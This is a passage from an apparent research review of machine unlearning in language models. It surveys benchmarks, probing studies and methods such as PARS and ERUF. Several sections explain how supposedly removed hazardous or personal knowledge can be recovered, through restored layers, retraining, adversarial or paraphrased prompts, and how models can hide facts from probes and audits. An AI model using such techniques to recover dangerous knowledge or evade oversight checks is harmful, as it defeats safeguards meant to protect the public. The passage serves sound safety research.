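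One test used TOFU, a benchmark in which a model learns about 200 invented authors and must then forget some of them. With 20 authors to forget, the forgetting score rose from 3.2 to about 78 out of 100, while the score for other knowledge fell only from 75.9 to between 73 and 74. For real people the model already knew, the forgetting score rose from 36.8 to 79.6 in the better of two versions. The score for knowledge of comparable people fell from 61.4 to 55.8, and accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 75.5% to 68.8%.

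A test on news articles compared the smoothed model with a model retrained without them. The smoothed model's overlap with the original wording fell from 57.9 to 8.8, below the retrained model's 20.2. But it still answered questions about the articles better than the retrained model did. Its score on those questions fell only from 64.4 to 46.8, while the retrained model scored 32.8. All these scores come from outputs, so they don't show whether the facts remain in the hidden states.

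The method is also hard to classify as downstream. A teacher with smoothing only in layers 6 to 8 worked nearly as well as one with smoothing in every layer. Attention in early layers helps combine the parts of a name, so smoothing there may disturb the lookup. Because the training compares only predictions, the model can also match the teacher by changing other parts of the network.

An earlier method, from *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say* (2025), suppresses attention to words that carry facts. In *Unlearning Is Not Just Erasing* (2026), Chen, Ye and colleagues object that this can also weaken the same words in harmless contexts. They instead target the particular points in a text where long-range attention heads attend to an earlier sensitive word. Training penalises the average attention weight these heads give the sensitive word at those points. It changes only small additions to the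 attention matrices in the layers that contain the selected heads, and leaves the MLPs unchanged.

On WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, the method cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 71.9% to 27.3% in biology and from 45.4% to 28.0% in cybersecurity, close to the 25% expected from guessing. As a side effect, its MMLU score fell from 68.2% to 62.8% and its accuracy on school mathematics from 67.8% to 58.8%. The model also resisted six attacks better than the alternatives did. These attacks used altered prompts, follow-up questions or repeated sampling.

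But another of their experiments shows that much of the knowledge remained. When they put the original model's signals back on the selected routes, average accuracy on the hazardous questions rose from 27.7% to 47.2%, compared with 58.6% before unlearning. Restoring the same number of random routes raised it only to 28.8%. The selected routes therefore brought back nearly two thirds of the lost accuracy. Someone with the weights could try to reopen the routes by retraining.

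## What remains in the hidden states of unlearned models

Chen and colleagues restored some of the original model's signals and showed that hazardous knowledge had survived unlearning. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) instead searched the unlearned models' own hidden states. They tested six unlearning methods and could often read out answers that the models no longer gave. But they searched only the positions where a model produces its answer, so their results don't show whether an unlearned model still looks up facts when it reads a name.

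### Three benchmarks and six methods

TOFU is a benchmark with 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. A model has to forget between 1% and 10% of the authors, depending on the version of the test. No other text mentions these people, so a second model trained only on the remaining authors shows how a model without the knowledge would behave.

MUSE tests whether a model can continue passages from news articles and the Harry Potter books word for word, and whether it can answer questions about their content. Reisizadeh and colleagues used the news part, with 100 articles and 100 questions.

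WMDP covers hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Models learn this knowledge in ordinary training, so there is usually no model without it to compare against. Reisizadeh and colleagues made WMDP's multiple-choice biology questions open-ended and had a language model grade how much the answers revealed.

| Method | What the training does | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | Raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set | MUSE, WMDP |
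| NPO | Treats forget-set answers as bad examples and makes them less likely than in the original model | All three |
| SimNPO | Works like NPO, but adjusts for the length of the answer instead of comparing with the original model | All three |
| RMU | Pushes the hidden states for forget-set text towards a random vector at a chosen layer | TOFU, WMDP |
| SURE | Makes large changes, but only to the parts of the model that matter most for the forget set | MUSE |
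| SAM | Adds a term to NPO that makes small changes to the weights less likely to undo it | MUSE |

Of the six unlearning methods, only RMU acts directly on hidden states. The models were Llama 3.2 1B for TOFU, Llama 2 7B for MUSE and Zephyr 7B for WMDP.

### How an output can hide what the hidden state contains

Reisizadeh and colleagues begin with a theorem about the model's last step. This step multiplies the final hidden state $R$ by a matrix $W$ and adds a vector $b$, which gives a score $V_i$ to every token $i$ in the vocabulary. The scores then become probabilities:

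$$V = WR + b, \qquad P(i) = \frac{e^{V_i}}{\sum_j e^{V_j}}$$

Adding the same number to every score leaves the output probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor. Suppose that moving the hidden state in some direction $v$ raises all the scores by the same amount. The hidden state could then encode a secret $S$, such as the answer to a question, by its position along $v$ without affecting the output probabilities.

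The output layer is "$\varepsilon$-insensitive" to a direction $v$ of length 1 if the amounts that $v$ adds to the scores are almost equal:

$$\min_{\lambda}\ \max_i\ |(Wv)_i - \lambda| \le \varepsilon$$

The theorem splits the hidden state's position along $v$ into an average $\mu_S$, which depends on the secret, and random noise with variance $\tau^2$. It then gives two bounds:

$$I(S;R) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\log\left(1 + \frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right), \qquad I(S;Z \mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\,\text{Var}(\mu_S)$$

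Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. $Z$ is the token the model produces, $C$ is the text so far, and $N(\mu_S)$ measures how widely $\mu_S$ varies. For a normal distribution, $N(\mu_S)$ is the variance.

If $\mu_S$ is Gaussian with variance 3 and the noise has variance 1, the hidden state carries at least $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 4 = 1$ bit about the secret. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the output carries at most about 0.0004 bits.

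The first bound holds because the hidden state's component along $v$ is a signal plus noise, and a signal that varies more than the noise must carry information. For the second, switching between two secrets $s$ and $s'$ changes the scores by $(\mu_s - \mu_{s'})Wv$. The part common to all tokens cancels, which leaves a change of at most $\varepsilon\,|\mu_s - \mu_{s'}|$ in any score. The difference between the two output distributions is at most half the square of that change, and averaging over pairs of secrets gives the bound.

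The first bound depends on the layers that produce the hidden state and the second on the output layer, so an engineer can make the output uninformative without affecting the hidden state. The theorem shows that this is possible, but not that any unlearning method does it. It also assumes that the noise is independent of the text so far. An ordinary transformer can't satisfy this assumption exactly, because it computes the hidden state from that text without any randomness.

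### A probe that writes out the answer

To test real models, Reisizadeh and colleagues used a generative probe, which produces an answer instead of choosing from a list. For each layer, they copied the unlearned model's output layer and trained the copy to produce the forget-set answers from that layer's hidden states, keeping the rest of the model fixed. The probe predicts the first token of the answer from the hidden state at the last prompt token, and each later token from the hidden state at the token before it. They trained it on 80% of the forget set and tested it on the other 20%, so it couldn't succeed just by memorising answers.

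On TOFU, the probes recovered more information than appeared in the output for almost all methods. On MUSE, the original model scored 56.3 for continuing articles word for word, and NPO, SURE and SAM reduced this score to 0.3 or less. Probes still recovered a significant amount of the articles' wording from several layers of the models unlearned with these methods. On questions about the news, the probes did better than the output only in the final layers. For example, when asked what year the entertainer Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, the models unlearned with NPO, SAM and SimNPO answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, but probes three layers before the end gave the right year, 2005.

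On WMDP, models unlearned with GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO revealed almost nothing in their open answers, but the probes recovered substantial hazardous content. RMU had seemed to remove more knowledge than NPO and SimNPO because its multiple-choice accuracy was lower (31.2% compared with 42.5% and 41.6%), but it leaked more than they did under the generative probe. Earlier linear probes had also found little in RMU models, so a multiple-choice test or a simple probe can miss knowledge that a stronger probe finds.

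The news results are consistent with the model still forming the answer and unlearning causing the last few layers to suppress it. The results are weaker in earlier layers, but this doesn't show that unlearning removed anything there, because answers usually become readable only in the late layers of ordinary models too.

The probe may also get some answers right because of what it learned in its own training, not because the information remains in the hidden states. For Llama 2 7B, a copy of the output layer has about 131 million trainable parameters. Unless the split kept authors apart, the held-out TOFU questions concern the same 20 authors as the training questions. A probe that has learned an author's nationality from one question could then predict the author's native language when another question asks for it.

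The missing control is a model that never learned the forget set. In *TULIP*, a Llama 3.1 8B model trained only on the other TOFU authors still predicted 61% of the tokens in the forget-set answers when given the correct preceding tokens, presumably because much of an answer is ordinary phrasing.

The researchers then took a single hidden state at the final position from a model that had learned the facts and inserted it into the one that hadn't. Accuracy rose to 100%. The later layers could therefore output facts they had never learned, once they received the right hidden state. An unlearning method that damages only this last stage interferes with a general ability and leaves the learned facts intact.

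### Training a model against the probe

Reisizadeh and colleagues propose a remedy, Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression (PARS). It trains probes on several layers to recover the forget set, while training the model to make even the best probes fail:

$$\min_\theta\ L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}} - \beta L_{\text{probe}}$$

The first term is the NPO loss, the second preserves performance on the retain set, and the third is the probes' average error, which the model is trained to increase. The weights are $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The table compares PARS with other methods before and after brief retraining on forget-set material. Lower scores are better.

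| Method | TOFU answers, before | After | News wording, before | After | News questions, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 18.6 | 20.4 | 0.3 | 41.5 | 41.3 | 50.1 |
| SimNPO | 15.6 | 22.4 | 13.9 | 78.9 | 47.1 | 52.7 |
| SURE | – | – | 0.0 | 39.5 | 38.7 | 49.5 |
| SAM | – | – | 0.0 | 41.3 | 42.3 | 50.1 |
| PARS | 13.0 | 20.4 | 0.9 | 26.8 | 40.1 | 45.3 |

PARS showed its clearest gain on news wording after retraining, where it scored 35% lower than SAM, a method designed to resist retraining. The paper's text gives this figure as 61%, which doesn't match its table. The gain on news questions was about 10%, and PARS did no better than NPO on TOFU after retraining. On the retain set, PARS scored about as well as the other methods.

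Retraining probably also taught the models some of the material again. SimNPO's score for news wording rose to 78.9, well above the original model's 56.3, so recovered knowledge can't account for all of it. An earlier paper, *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024), avoids this problem by testing relearning on facts that can't be inferred from the ones used for retraining. For facts from pretraining, retraining recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy after gradient ascent, RMU or training on false facts, as long as the unlearning had preserved the model's other abilities. PARS has not yet been tested this way.

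A score near zero means that the model avoids the text, not necessarily that it doesn't know it. Zare Zade and colleagues retrained a model without the news articles for comparison, and even its output shared some of the articles' wording, as any sensible continuation would.

PARS shows the same problem on a test of whether a text was in the training data. A lower score on this test is supposed to mean less memorisation. The original TOFU model scored −1.8, the other methods between −3.1 and −6.3, and PARS −104.6. A model that had never seen the texts would be very unlikely to assign them such low probabilities. An outsider might therefore be able to tell which texts someone wanted to remove.

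PARS also leaves much of the information accessible. When the models answered each news question 64 times, the leakage score was 80.6 for PARS and 96.4 for the original model. Training with PARS took about two hours longer than with NPO and needed 15% to 50% more memory. Reisizadeh and colleagues did not test PARS on WMDP.

For eager retrieval, the main limit of the PARS probes is that they predict only the next token, which is seldom a fact about the person. So although they read every position in the forget-set text, including the names, PARS could satisfy them while "basketball" remains in the hidden state at "Jordan". The probes also cover only four layers, all in the second half of each model.

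### Traces of the forget set

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, measured something different, namely whether a hidden state reveals that a text belongs to the forget set. They call this membership, $Y$, and compare the hidden states of the same model before unlearning, $B$, and after it, $U$. The information about membership in the original model has two parts:

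$$I(Y;B) = I_{\text{unlearned}} + I_{\text{residual}}$$

The unlearned part is present only in $B$, while the residual part is present in both $B$ and $U$. To estimate the residual part, they trained one linear probe on each model and required the two probes to make the same predictions. The probes read the final layer, but the paper does not specify the token position.

On TOFU, the residual information in Llama 8B was 0.41 bits after plain gradient ascent, 0.26 after NPO, 0.14 after SimNPO and 0.08 after RMU. A model retrained without the forget set had 0.002 bits, so the probes weren't just detecting differences in content between the two sets of authors. Reisizadeh and colleagues' experiments lack this control.

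The exact figures are less reliable than the ranking. All the methods started from the same model, so the unlearned and residual parts should add up to the same total for every method, but for Llama the total is 0.63 bits after gradient ascent and 0.89 after RMU.

Unlearned models that retain more residual information also tend to be more vulnerable to attack. Across models of up to 7 billion parameters, residual information correlated with attack success at 0.60 to 0.71 for attacks that retrain the model and 0.45 to 0.56 for attacks that alter its hidden states. The correlations for a standard membership test were lower, at 0.39 to 0.51 and 0.24 to 0.44 respectively. An auditor could therefore measure residual information to identify models that need closer testing.

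This audit can't show that a particular fact is gone. A model that says "I don't know" about exactly 20 authors might have lost every fact about them and still reveal that they were in the forget set. A model could also retain the facts without revealing which authors were in the forget set, which could explain why RMU did best in this audit but worse than NPO and SimNPO under the generative probe on WMDP. The two studies also used different data and models.

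Goel and colleagues turned their probes into a filter that refuses to answer when both probes indicate that a question is about the forget set. For RMU, this raised the match with the retrained model's outputs from 0.72 to 0.83 and lowered general performance from 0.51 to 0.49. But the filter requires the provider to keep the original model and run it on every question, which is a serious drawback if the goal is to delete someone's data.

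### Early layers that hardly change

Some of the best evidence that unlearning acts late comes from Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*. They translated TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, then taught Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B about its fictitious authors in one language. Next, they trained the models to answer "I don't know" to questions about two of those authors, in the same language or another, and tested them in all five languages.

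After Qwen learned facts about a set of authors in English, unlearning them in English lowered its score on English questions about those authors from 93 to 3 out of 100. A model that had learned the facts in Turkish scored 99 on Turkish questions but only 11 on English ones. Unlearning in English still lowered its Turkish score by 55 points, so the change must have affected something that the two languages share.

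Xiang and colleagues compared hidden states at the last token of the prompt before and after unlearning. The states pointed in nearly the same direction in early and middle layers and diverged only in later ones. They conclude that unlearning mostly suppresses the answer without removing the knowledge behind it.

This comparison is fairly insensitive, because hidden states in these models have a high cosine similarity even for unrelated questions. Another analysis in the paper projects the hidden states onto the two directions in which they vary most. In that projection, the original and unlearned states for Chinese questions are clearly separated by layer 10. So the claim that hidden states "hardly change" describes their overall direction and may not apply to every piece of information in them.

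Their recovery experiment is more convincing than the generative probe, whose main weakness was that it had trained on 80% of the answers. They used questions about other authors to calculate a general correction for the effect of unlearning, then applied it to the unlearned model's hidden states. The correction restored about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. A correction calculated this way can't contain the forgotten answers, so the model must still have held them.

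The percentages are upper limits because the researchers chose the strength of the correction on the same questions they used to measure recovery. The test also covered only two forgotten authors at a time, and only facts the models had learned in a short period of extra training.

### Restoring one original layer

RMU and a related method, ELM, change only a few early layers. Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, found that these changes were no harder to reverse than suppression near the output, although we might expect upstream changes to be harder. They tested public versions of Zephyr 7B on 1,273 multiple-choice questions from the biology part of WMDP.

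| Version | Layers changed | Accuracy | Accuracy with original layers restored | Probe on its own hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 65% | – | 67% |
| RMU | 3 | 30% | 63% (one layer) | 33% |
| ELM | 4 | 24% | 64% (two layers) | 32% |
| SimNPO | All | 46% | 55% (one layer), 64% (eight layers) | 53% |

Restoring one of the three layers that RMU changed brought back almost all the lost accuracy. The facts were probably not in any one of these layers, because putting a single RMU layer into the original model left its accuracy at 64% to 66%. More likely, the three changed layers together disrupt the input that later layers need to retrieve the facts. The later layers keep their original weights, so they can retrieve the facts again once the input is good enough.

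After further training, a model's later layers can still process hidden states from the earlier version of the model. Sharma and Trivedi call this property representational inertia and found it in thirteen pairs of models, including models trained to refuse harmful requests.

In a second experiment, they replaced the unlearned model's hidden states at every token position with the original model's. At layer 6, this raised RMU's accuracy to 63%, but replacing only the last position had no effect. To test whether the answers came from the original model, they gave that model the same questions with the options in a different order. The unlearned model then chose the correct letter for the reordered question 61% of the time and the correct letter for its own version 13% of the time.

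They conclude that the original model's hidden states carry the answer. This doesn't necessarily follow, because hidden states from every position also carry the question. The unlearned model may have received the reordered question and answered it using knowledge in its own later layers.

The probes avoid this ambiguity by using only the unlearned model. Sharma and Trivedi don't say which token position they read. Probes that predicted the letter of the right answer were only slightly more accurate for RMU and ELM than the 25% expected from guessing. Probes that judged each option separately were more accurate, at 48% for RMU, 51% for ELM and 63% for the original model. A simple adjustment that didn't require access to the original model raised accuracy from 31% to 49% for RMU and from 24% to 39% for ELM. Some of the knowledge is therefore accessible without the original model, but far from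 all of it.

RMU and ELM therefore seem to hide facts from a probe while leaving most of the weights that encode those facts unchanged, as suppressing an entity cell could. An engineer who relied on the probe would wrongly pass these models.

Restoring an original layer is useful for diagnosis but isn't much of a threat in itself, since anyone who has that layer probably has the whole original model. The greater risk is that further training repairs the damaged input. This fits Deeb and Roger's finding that retraining restores most of the accuracy after RMU.

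### Evidence at the name itself

Information at the answer position could come from a lookup at the name, or the model could combine the name with the rest of the question at a later position and retrieve the fact there. Chen and colleagues' restored routes and Xiang and colleagues' correction also leave the second possibility open.

TOFU is a particularly poor guide to eager retrieval because models learn each of its facts from one fixed question and answer. Allen-Zhu and Li's models often failed to attach facts to a name when trained on only one wording of each fact. Some TOFU facts may therefore never have been available in the hidden states at the author's name, even before unlearning.

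Newer audits don't necessarily close this gap. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) introduces a score for how much knowledge can be recovered from each layer by patching. Its reference is a model trained only on the retain set, a control that the generative probe lacks, but the score also uses the positions that predict the answer.

Rewording the question gives an indirect clue to what remains in the hidden states, because the name stays the same while the other words change. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) taught invented facts to small models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. Some unlearned models closely matched a retrained model on the wordings used in training. On new wordings, the loss on the supposedly forgotten facts was still 2.82 nats lower than for a model that had never learned them, making the probability about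 17 times as high.

Yang and Yeung report that methods such as gradient ascent and NPO mostly suppressed the wordings in their training data. Methods that changed the weights more directly made the models forget across wordings, but also damaged facts the models were supposed to keep. We would expect this pattern if the first group leaves the lookup at the name intact and the second disrupts it, although Yang and Yeung didn't examine hidden states.

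In *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Yamashita, Ito and colleagues (2025) study internal representations at the last token of a name. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B only the names of real people, so no question could have triggered retrieval. They report that methods that suppress outputs, such as gradient ascent and NPO, leave the models' representations of those people largely intact. This is the most direct support for the view that a name still triggers retrieval after unlearning.

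An intact representation doesn't prove that a particular fact is still there. A stricter test is to train a probe for one relation, such as a person's occupation, on the hidden state at the last token of names outside the forget set, and then apply it to the forgotten names in the original model, the unlearned model and a model that never learned about those people.

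## Making a model treat a known person as unknown

Yamashita and colleagues found that common unlearning methods leave a person's representation at the last token of the person's name largely intact. They therefore tried to change that representation directly, so that the model would process a famous person's name like a name that wasn't in its training data. Their method builds on evidence that models represent known and unknown names differently.

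### Signals for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such signals with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a hidden state $x$ as a sum of a few directions, which are often easier to interpret than the hidden state itself:

$$a = \text{JumpReLU}(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad x \approx aW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

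The list $a$ is much longer than $x$, and its entries are called latents. JumpReLU sets every entry below a threshold to zero. Each remaining latent scales one row of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which is that latent's direction. Training penalises both the error in reconstructing $x$ and the number of active latents.

Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B and 9B about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and left out the rest. They then compared how often each latent was active at the last token of known and unknown names. Some latents separated the two groups for all four types of entity. One was active for "Michael Jordan" and another for the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The same two latents distinguished the film *12 Angry Men* from the invented *20 Angry Men*.

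The researchers then steered the model by adding a multiple of a latent's direction to the hidden state. Adding the "unknown" direction from the last token of the name onwards made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. It also made the model refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the "known" direction made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it would otherwise decline to discuss.

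Steering also affected the attention heads that extract attributes, which normally attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the "unknown" direction reduced their attention to known names, so the model could fail to use facts still present at the name. The effects were weaker in the 9B model.

### What later tests confirmed

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, reproduced the steering result in Gemma 2 2B. On 400 questions about unknown entities, steering raised the share of non-answers from 33% to 79%, but the added vector was about twice as long as the hidden state. When they set the "unknown" latent at the name to a high value within its normal range, non-answers rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. A value far outside that range raised them by 12 points. This effect was still smaller than that of the original steering, probably in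 part because this test changed only one token.

In another of their tests, Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when a question used an entity's common name, such as "Battlefield Play4Free", instead of a rare alias, such as "BFP4F". Copying the whole hidden state from the common name to the alias raised accuracy by 10.6 points, while copying only the value of the "known" latent lowered it by 0.2. The latent seems to indicate that facts are available without containing them.

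Evidence from other models is mixed. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) reports that pushing unfamiliar names towards "familiar" in Polish-language models lowered refusals from 73% to zero, while equally large pushes in random directions only produced broken text. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), steering along a direction that perfectly separated fake entities from real ones moved the output towards fabrication, not refusal. A direction that detects unknown names may therefore not make a model decline to answer.

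Models can also recognise a name without knowing much about the person. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. In all four, probes separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly. Yet the smallest model gave consistently correct answers for none of 42 famous athletes, and the largest did so for only 19. Recognition and factual knowledge are evidently different, so removing one does not necessarily remove the other.

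### Moving a person to the unknown side

Yamashita and colleagues turned these signals into a training objective. They collected latents that were much more active for people described in Wikipedia than for the invented authors in TOFU, and others with the opposite pattern. They then gave the model only the name of the person to forget and minimised

$$L = \sum_{j \in \text{known}} \max(z_j + c,\ 0) + \sum_{j \in \text{unknown}} \max(-z_j + c,\ 0)$$

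Here $z_j$ is the value of latent $j$ at the last name token, before the autoencoder applies its threshold, and $c$ is 1. A "known" latent with a value of 3 adds 4 to the loss, and it adds nothing once its value falls to −1. An "unknown" latent stops adding to the loss when its value reaches 1. Training therefore has a definite end point, whereas gradient ascent can keep making the right answer less likely until the model breaks down. The researchers applied the loss to one randomly chosen layer at a time because using all layers at once was unstable.

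They tested the method on 100 real people from RWKU, a benchmark for unlearning public figures. Training stopped before accuracy on other people's facts fell by more than 10%. The table shows results for the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, with the best variant of each rival method. Lower numbers are better except in the last column.

| Method | All questions about the person | Adversarial prompts only | Facts to keep |
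|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 81.1% | 82.4% | 83.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 65.5% | 58.6% | 83.8% |
| NPO | 69.3% | 72.9% | 83.7% |
| RMU | 56.9% | 64.5% | 83.8% |
| Yamashita and colleagues | 46.8% | 56.3% | 83.5% |

The model forgot the most with the new method, but it still answered nearly half the questions. On adversarial prompts, which are designed to get around the unlearning, the new method beat gradient ascent by only 2.3 points.

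To compare the hidden states, Yamashita and colleagues trained the models further, until the models answered no questions about the person or had completed 200 rounds. Gradient ascent somewhat reduced the activity of the "known" latents but did not increase that of the "unknown" latents. It also left Geva and colleagues' attributes rate almost unchanged, so words associated with the person were about as readable from the hidden states at the name as before. The new method shifted both groups of latents and substantially lowered the attributes rate in the middle and later layers.

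The shift in the latents is almost guaranteed, because the method trains the model to produce it. The attributes rate is better evidence, since the loss doesn't include those words, but it can miss less prominent facts. The additional training may also have damaged other knowledge, so these internal results don't necessarily apply to the models in the table.

Sparse autoencoders have a mixed record in this role. *Position* (2025) concedes that they may be less effective for acting on concepts chosen in advance, and cites a negative result on unlearning biosecurity knowledge. *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) uses one only to detect when a model is producing text about the forget set. The model stays frozen, so all its knowledge remains in the weights.

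### ERUF: from a signature to a change in the weights

*Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Entity Representation Unlearning Framework (ERUF), which looks for a direction specific to each person instead of a general signal for unknown names.

The researchers wrote 5,824 prompts about 11 musical acts, based on 604 facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata. Some prompts ask for a fact directly, while others ask the model to confirm it or suggest a false one. They recorded the MLP activations for each prompt, averaged them over its tokens and put them on a common scale. An act's signature is then

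$$d = \text{mean}(S_{\text{own}}) - \text{mean}(S_{\text{other}})$$

where $S_{\text{own}}$ holds the activations for prompts about that act. Most of $S_{\text{other}}$ comes from prompts about the other acts, so the signature for Taylor Swift should capture more than the fact that she is a singer.

Next, they inserted a temporary component, which they call a capsule, into layers where the signature stands out most. It weakens the part of the hidden state that lies along the signature and leaves the rest unchanged. A gate controls its strength:

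$$g = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1.6(z-3)}}$$

Here $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which the hidden state's component along the signature exceeds its average. The gate is about 0.01 at $z = 0$, 0.5 at $z = 3$ and 0.96 at $z = 5$, so ordinary text should pass through almost unaffected.

The last stage makes the change permanent by distillation, or training the model to reproduce the behaviour that the capsule causes. Whenever the gate opens, the system saves the prompt, the answer with the capsule and the original factual answer. The researchers then train a LoRA adapter, a small addition to the model's weight matrices, to make the model more likely to give the capsule's answer. Other loss terms penalise the factual answer and the tokens of the act's name, and discourage changes on harmless prompts. After this training, the capsule is no longer needed.

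On Llama 3.1 8B, Mahmood and colleagues tried to recover information about the forgotten acts with 1,474 indirect or adversarial prompts. They counted an attempt as successful if the answer named the act or contained at least 15% of a list of associated keywords, or if the model gave associated tokens at least 2% of the probability. The success rate fell from 63.89% to 20.15%, while four other unlearning methods left it between 54% and 75%. Recovery still succeeded most often with prompts that pressed the model for a specific answer (34%) and prompts that asked for an answer in another language (33%).

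ERUF worked better on some models than on others. The 3-billion-parameter Llama never named the forgotten acts, so it would have passed a test that checks only for the name. But words associated with those acts were about three times as probable at the start of its answers as before unlearning. In an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, they were 11 times as probable.

Mahmood and colleagues describe their results as evidence that the representation is weaker and avoid "claiming complete deletion in the database sense". Their measures are indirect, and they acknowledge that retraining, new attacks or a wider search for prompts might recover more. In Llama 3.1 8B, hidden states for prompts about the forgotten acts changed 5.9 times as much as those for harmless prompts, but still had an average cosine similarity of about 0.96 to the original states. This average covers whole prompts, so it could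 hide a larger change at the name.

### Asking about a person without the name

If a model retrieves facts when it reads a name, an unlearning method could pass most tests by disrupting the lookup at that name alone. The model might still reveal the facts if a user described the person instead. Mahmood and colleagues therefore ran a name-agnostic test, in which no prompt contains the act's usual name. One prompt describes a South Asian vocalist associated with romantic Bollywood songs. Others use an alias, a quiz clue or a masked name with context.

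On these prompts, ERUF reduced the share of answers that named the forgotten act from 31.1% to 7.0% and the average share of associated keywords from 17.9% to 4.7%, so its effect extends beyond the exact name. Only one of the other four methods more than halved the share of answers with the name, and it barely affected the keywords.

But the test doesn't fully separate knowledge from names. Some prompts use "T. Swift" or Eminem's alter ego "Slim Shady", and either could trigger a lookup. The training also penalised the tokens of each act's name, so the model might identify the singer from a description and still avoid writing the name. The drop in keywords is harder to explain this way. However, the researchers also found that ERUF can suppress related musicians it was supposed to leave alone. If the model became less likely to discuss pop stars in general, its results on the name-agnostic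 test would improve too.

### The facts or only the route to them

Hiding recognition probably removes the route to the facts more than the facts themselves. This is certain for steering, which changes no weights.

For ERUF, the best evidence is that the adapter changes only attention matrices, so every MLP keeps its original weights. If the MLPs store most facts about Taylor Swift, those facts are still in the model after unlearning. The adapter could still prevent the model from using them, either by disrupting how early attention combines the parts of her name or by blocking extraction later.

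The results on four acts that also appear in RWKU fit this explanation. After ERUF, the average score for answering questions about them fell from 0.74 to 0.36, but the average score for filling in blanks in a text fell only from 0.79 to 0.60. For Taylor Swift, the fill-in-the-blank score fell from 0.90 to 0.80. A model that had lost the facts should do badly in both formats.

Yamashita and colleagues' method is harder to judge because it can change weights throughout the network. The lower attributes rate suggests that the model adds less information at the name, but the loss requires only that the name activate the right latents. Training could do this by breaking an early link between the name and the stored facts, much as suppressing an entity cell might. A user could then bypass the broken link by describing the person instead of naming them, and a little retraining might repair it.

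PARS, which trains a model to defeat probes, has a similar weakness because it also optimises a measurement of the hidden state. The relearning test is more informative here. If the unlearning removed only the route to the facts about the person, unrelated facts should return together.

### Famous people are harder to forget

How often a fact appears in the training data affects how well unlearning works. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, trained small models on biographies of 10,000 invented people, with some biographies appearing ten times as often as the rest. They then used gradient ascent to make the models forget answers to questions about these people.

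In the smallest model, accuracy on questions about a person's employer fell below 20% for both the frequent and the infrequent group. But when given the beginning of a biography, the model could still fill in the employer about 20 percentage points more often for the frequent group than for the infrequent group. Larger models preserved more of this ability to complete biographies while suppressing the answers to questions. Training the models to reply "I don't know" left biography completion above 98% for both groups.

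Krishnan and colleagues found the same pattern in OLMo 7B for real facts, such as capitals and book authors. Even when the model stopped answering questions about frequently mentioned facts, its score for judging the same answers true or false stayed at 99% or more of its original level. A model may therefore stop answering questions about a celebrity long before it loses the facts.

Methods based on recognition face a different problem with private individuals, because a model may already treat an obscure name as unknown, leaving little for the training to change. But Calderon and colleagues found that large models encode many obscure facts that they fail to recall, so marking someone as unknown might do little to protect an address that appears on two web pages.

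### Damage to related knowledge

Removing a model's knowledge of one person can also harm its knowledge of similar people, as happened with related musicians when ERUF was used. A likely reason is entanglement, meaning that the model uses some of the same structure for both.

*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* linked less overlap to less damage in an experiment on six models, each with 254 million parameters and trained on Wikipedia. For a share of the training that ranged from none to all of it, biology articles could update only one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer. The larger this share, the more the hidden states for biology differed from those for other topics.

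The researchers then made each model forget biology. With two unlearning methods, the same amount of forgetting did about a quarter as much damage to other knowledge in the most disentangled models as in the most entangled one. With a third method, the damage was lower by a factor of only about 1.3, and the margins of error overlapped. Unlearning damaged knowledge of neighbouring subjects, such as medicine and chemistry, more than knowledge of unrelated ones. The special training may have changed more than the models' entanglement.

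Image generators show a similar pattern. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) estimated how much a concept overlaps with others, with higher scores meaning more overlap. In one image generator, cats scored 0.65, castles 0.72 and dogs 0.92. After the researchers erased each concept, the scores for preserving its neighbours were 90.9, 85.0 and 77.1 respectively. Preservation was worse for concepts with more overlap, as we would expect from entanglement, but three concepts are too few to establish a general rule.

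These results are discouraging for anyone who wants to remove knowledge of a celebrity from an existing model. Ordinary training does nothing to keep one pop singer's representation separate from another's, and separating them afterwards is much harder than keeping them separate from the start.

### When the user supplies the fact again

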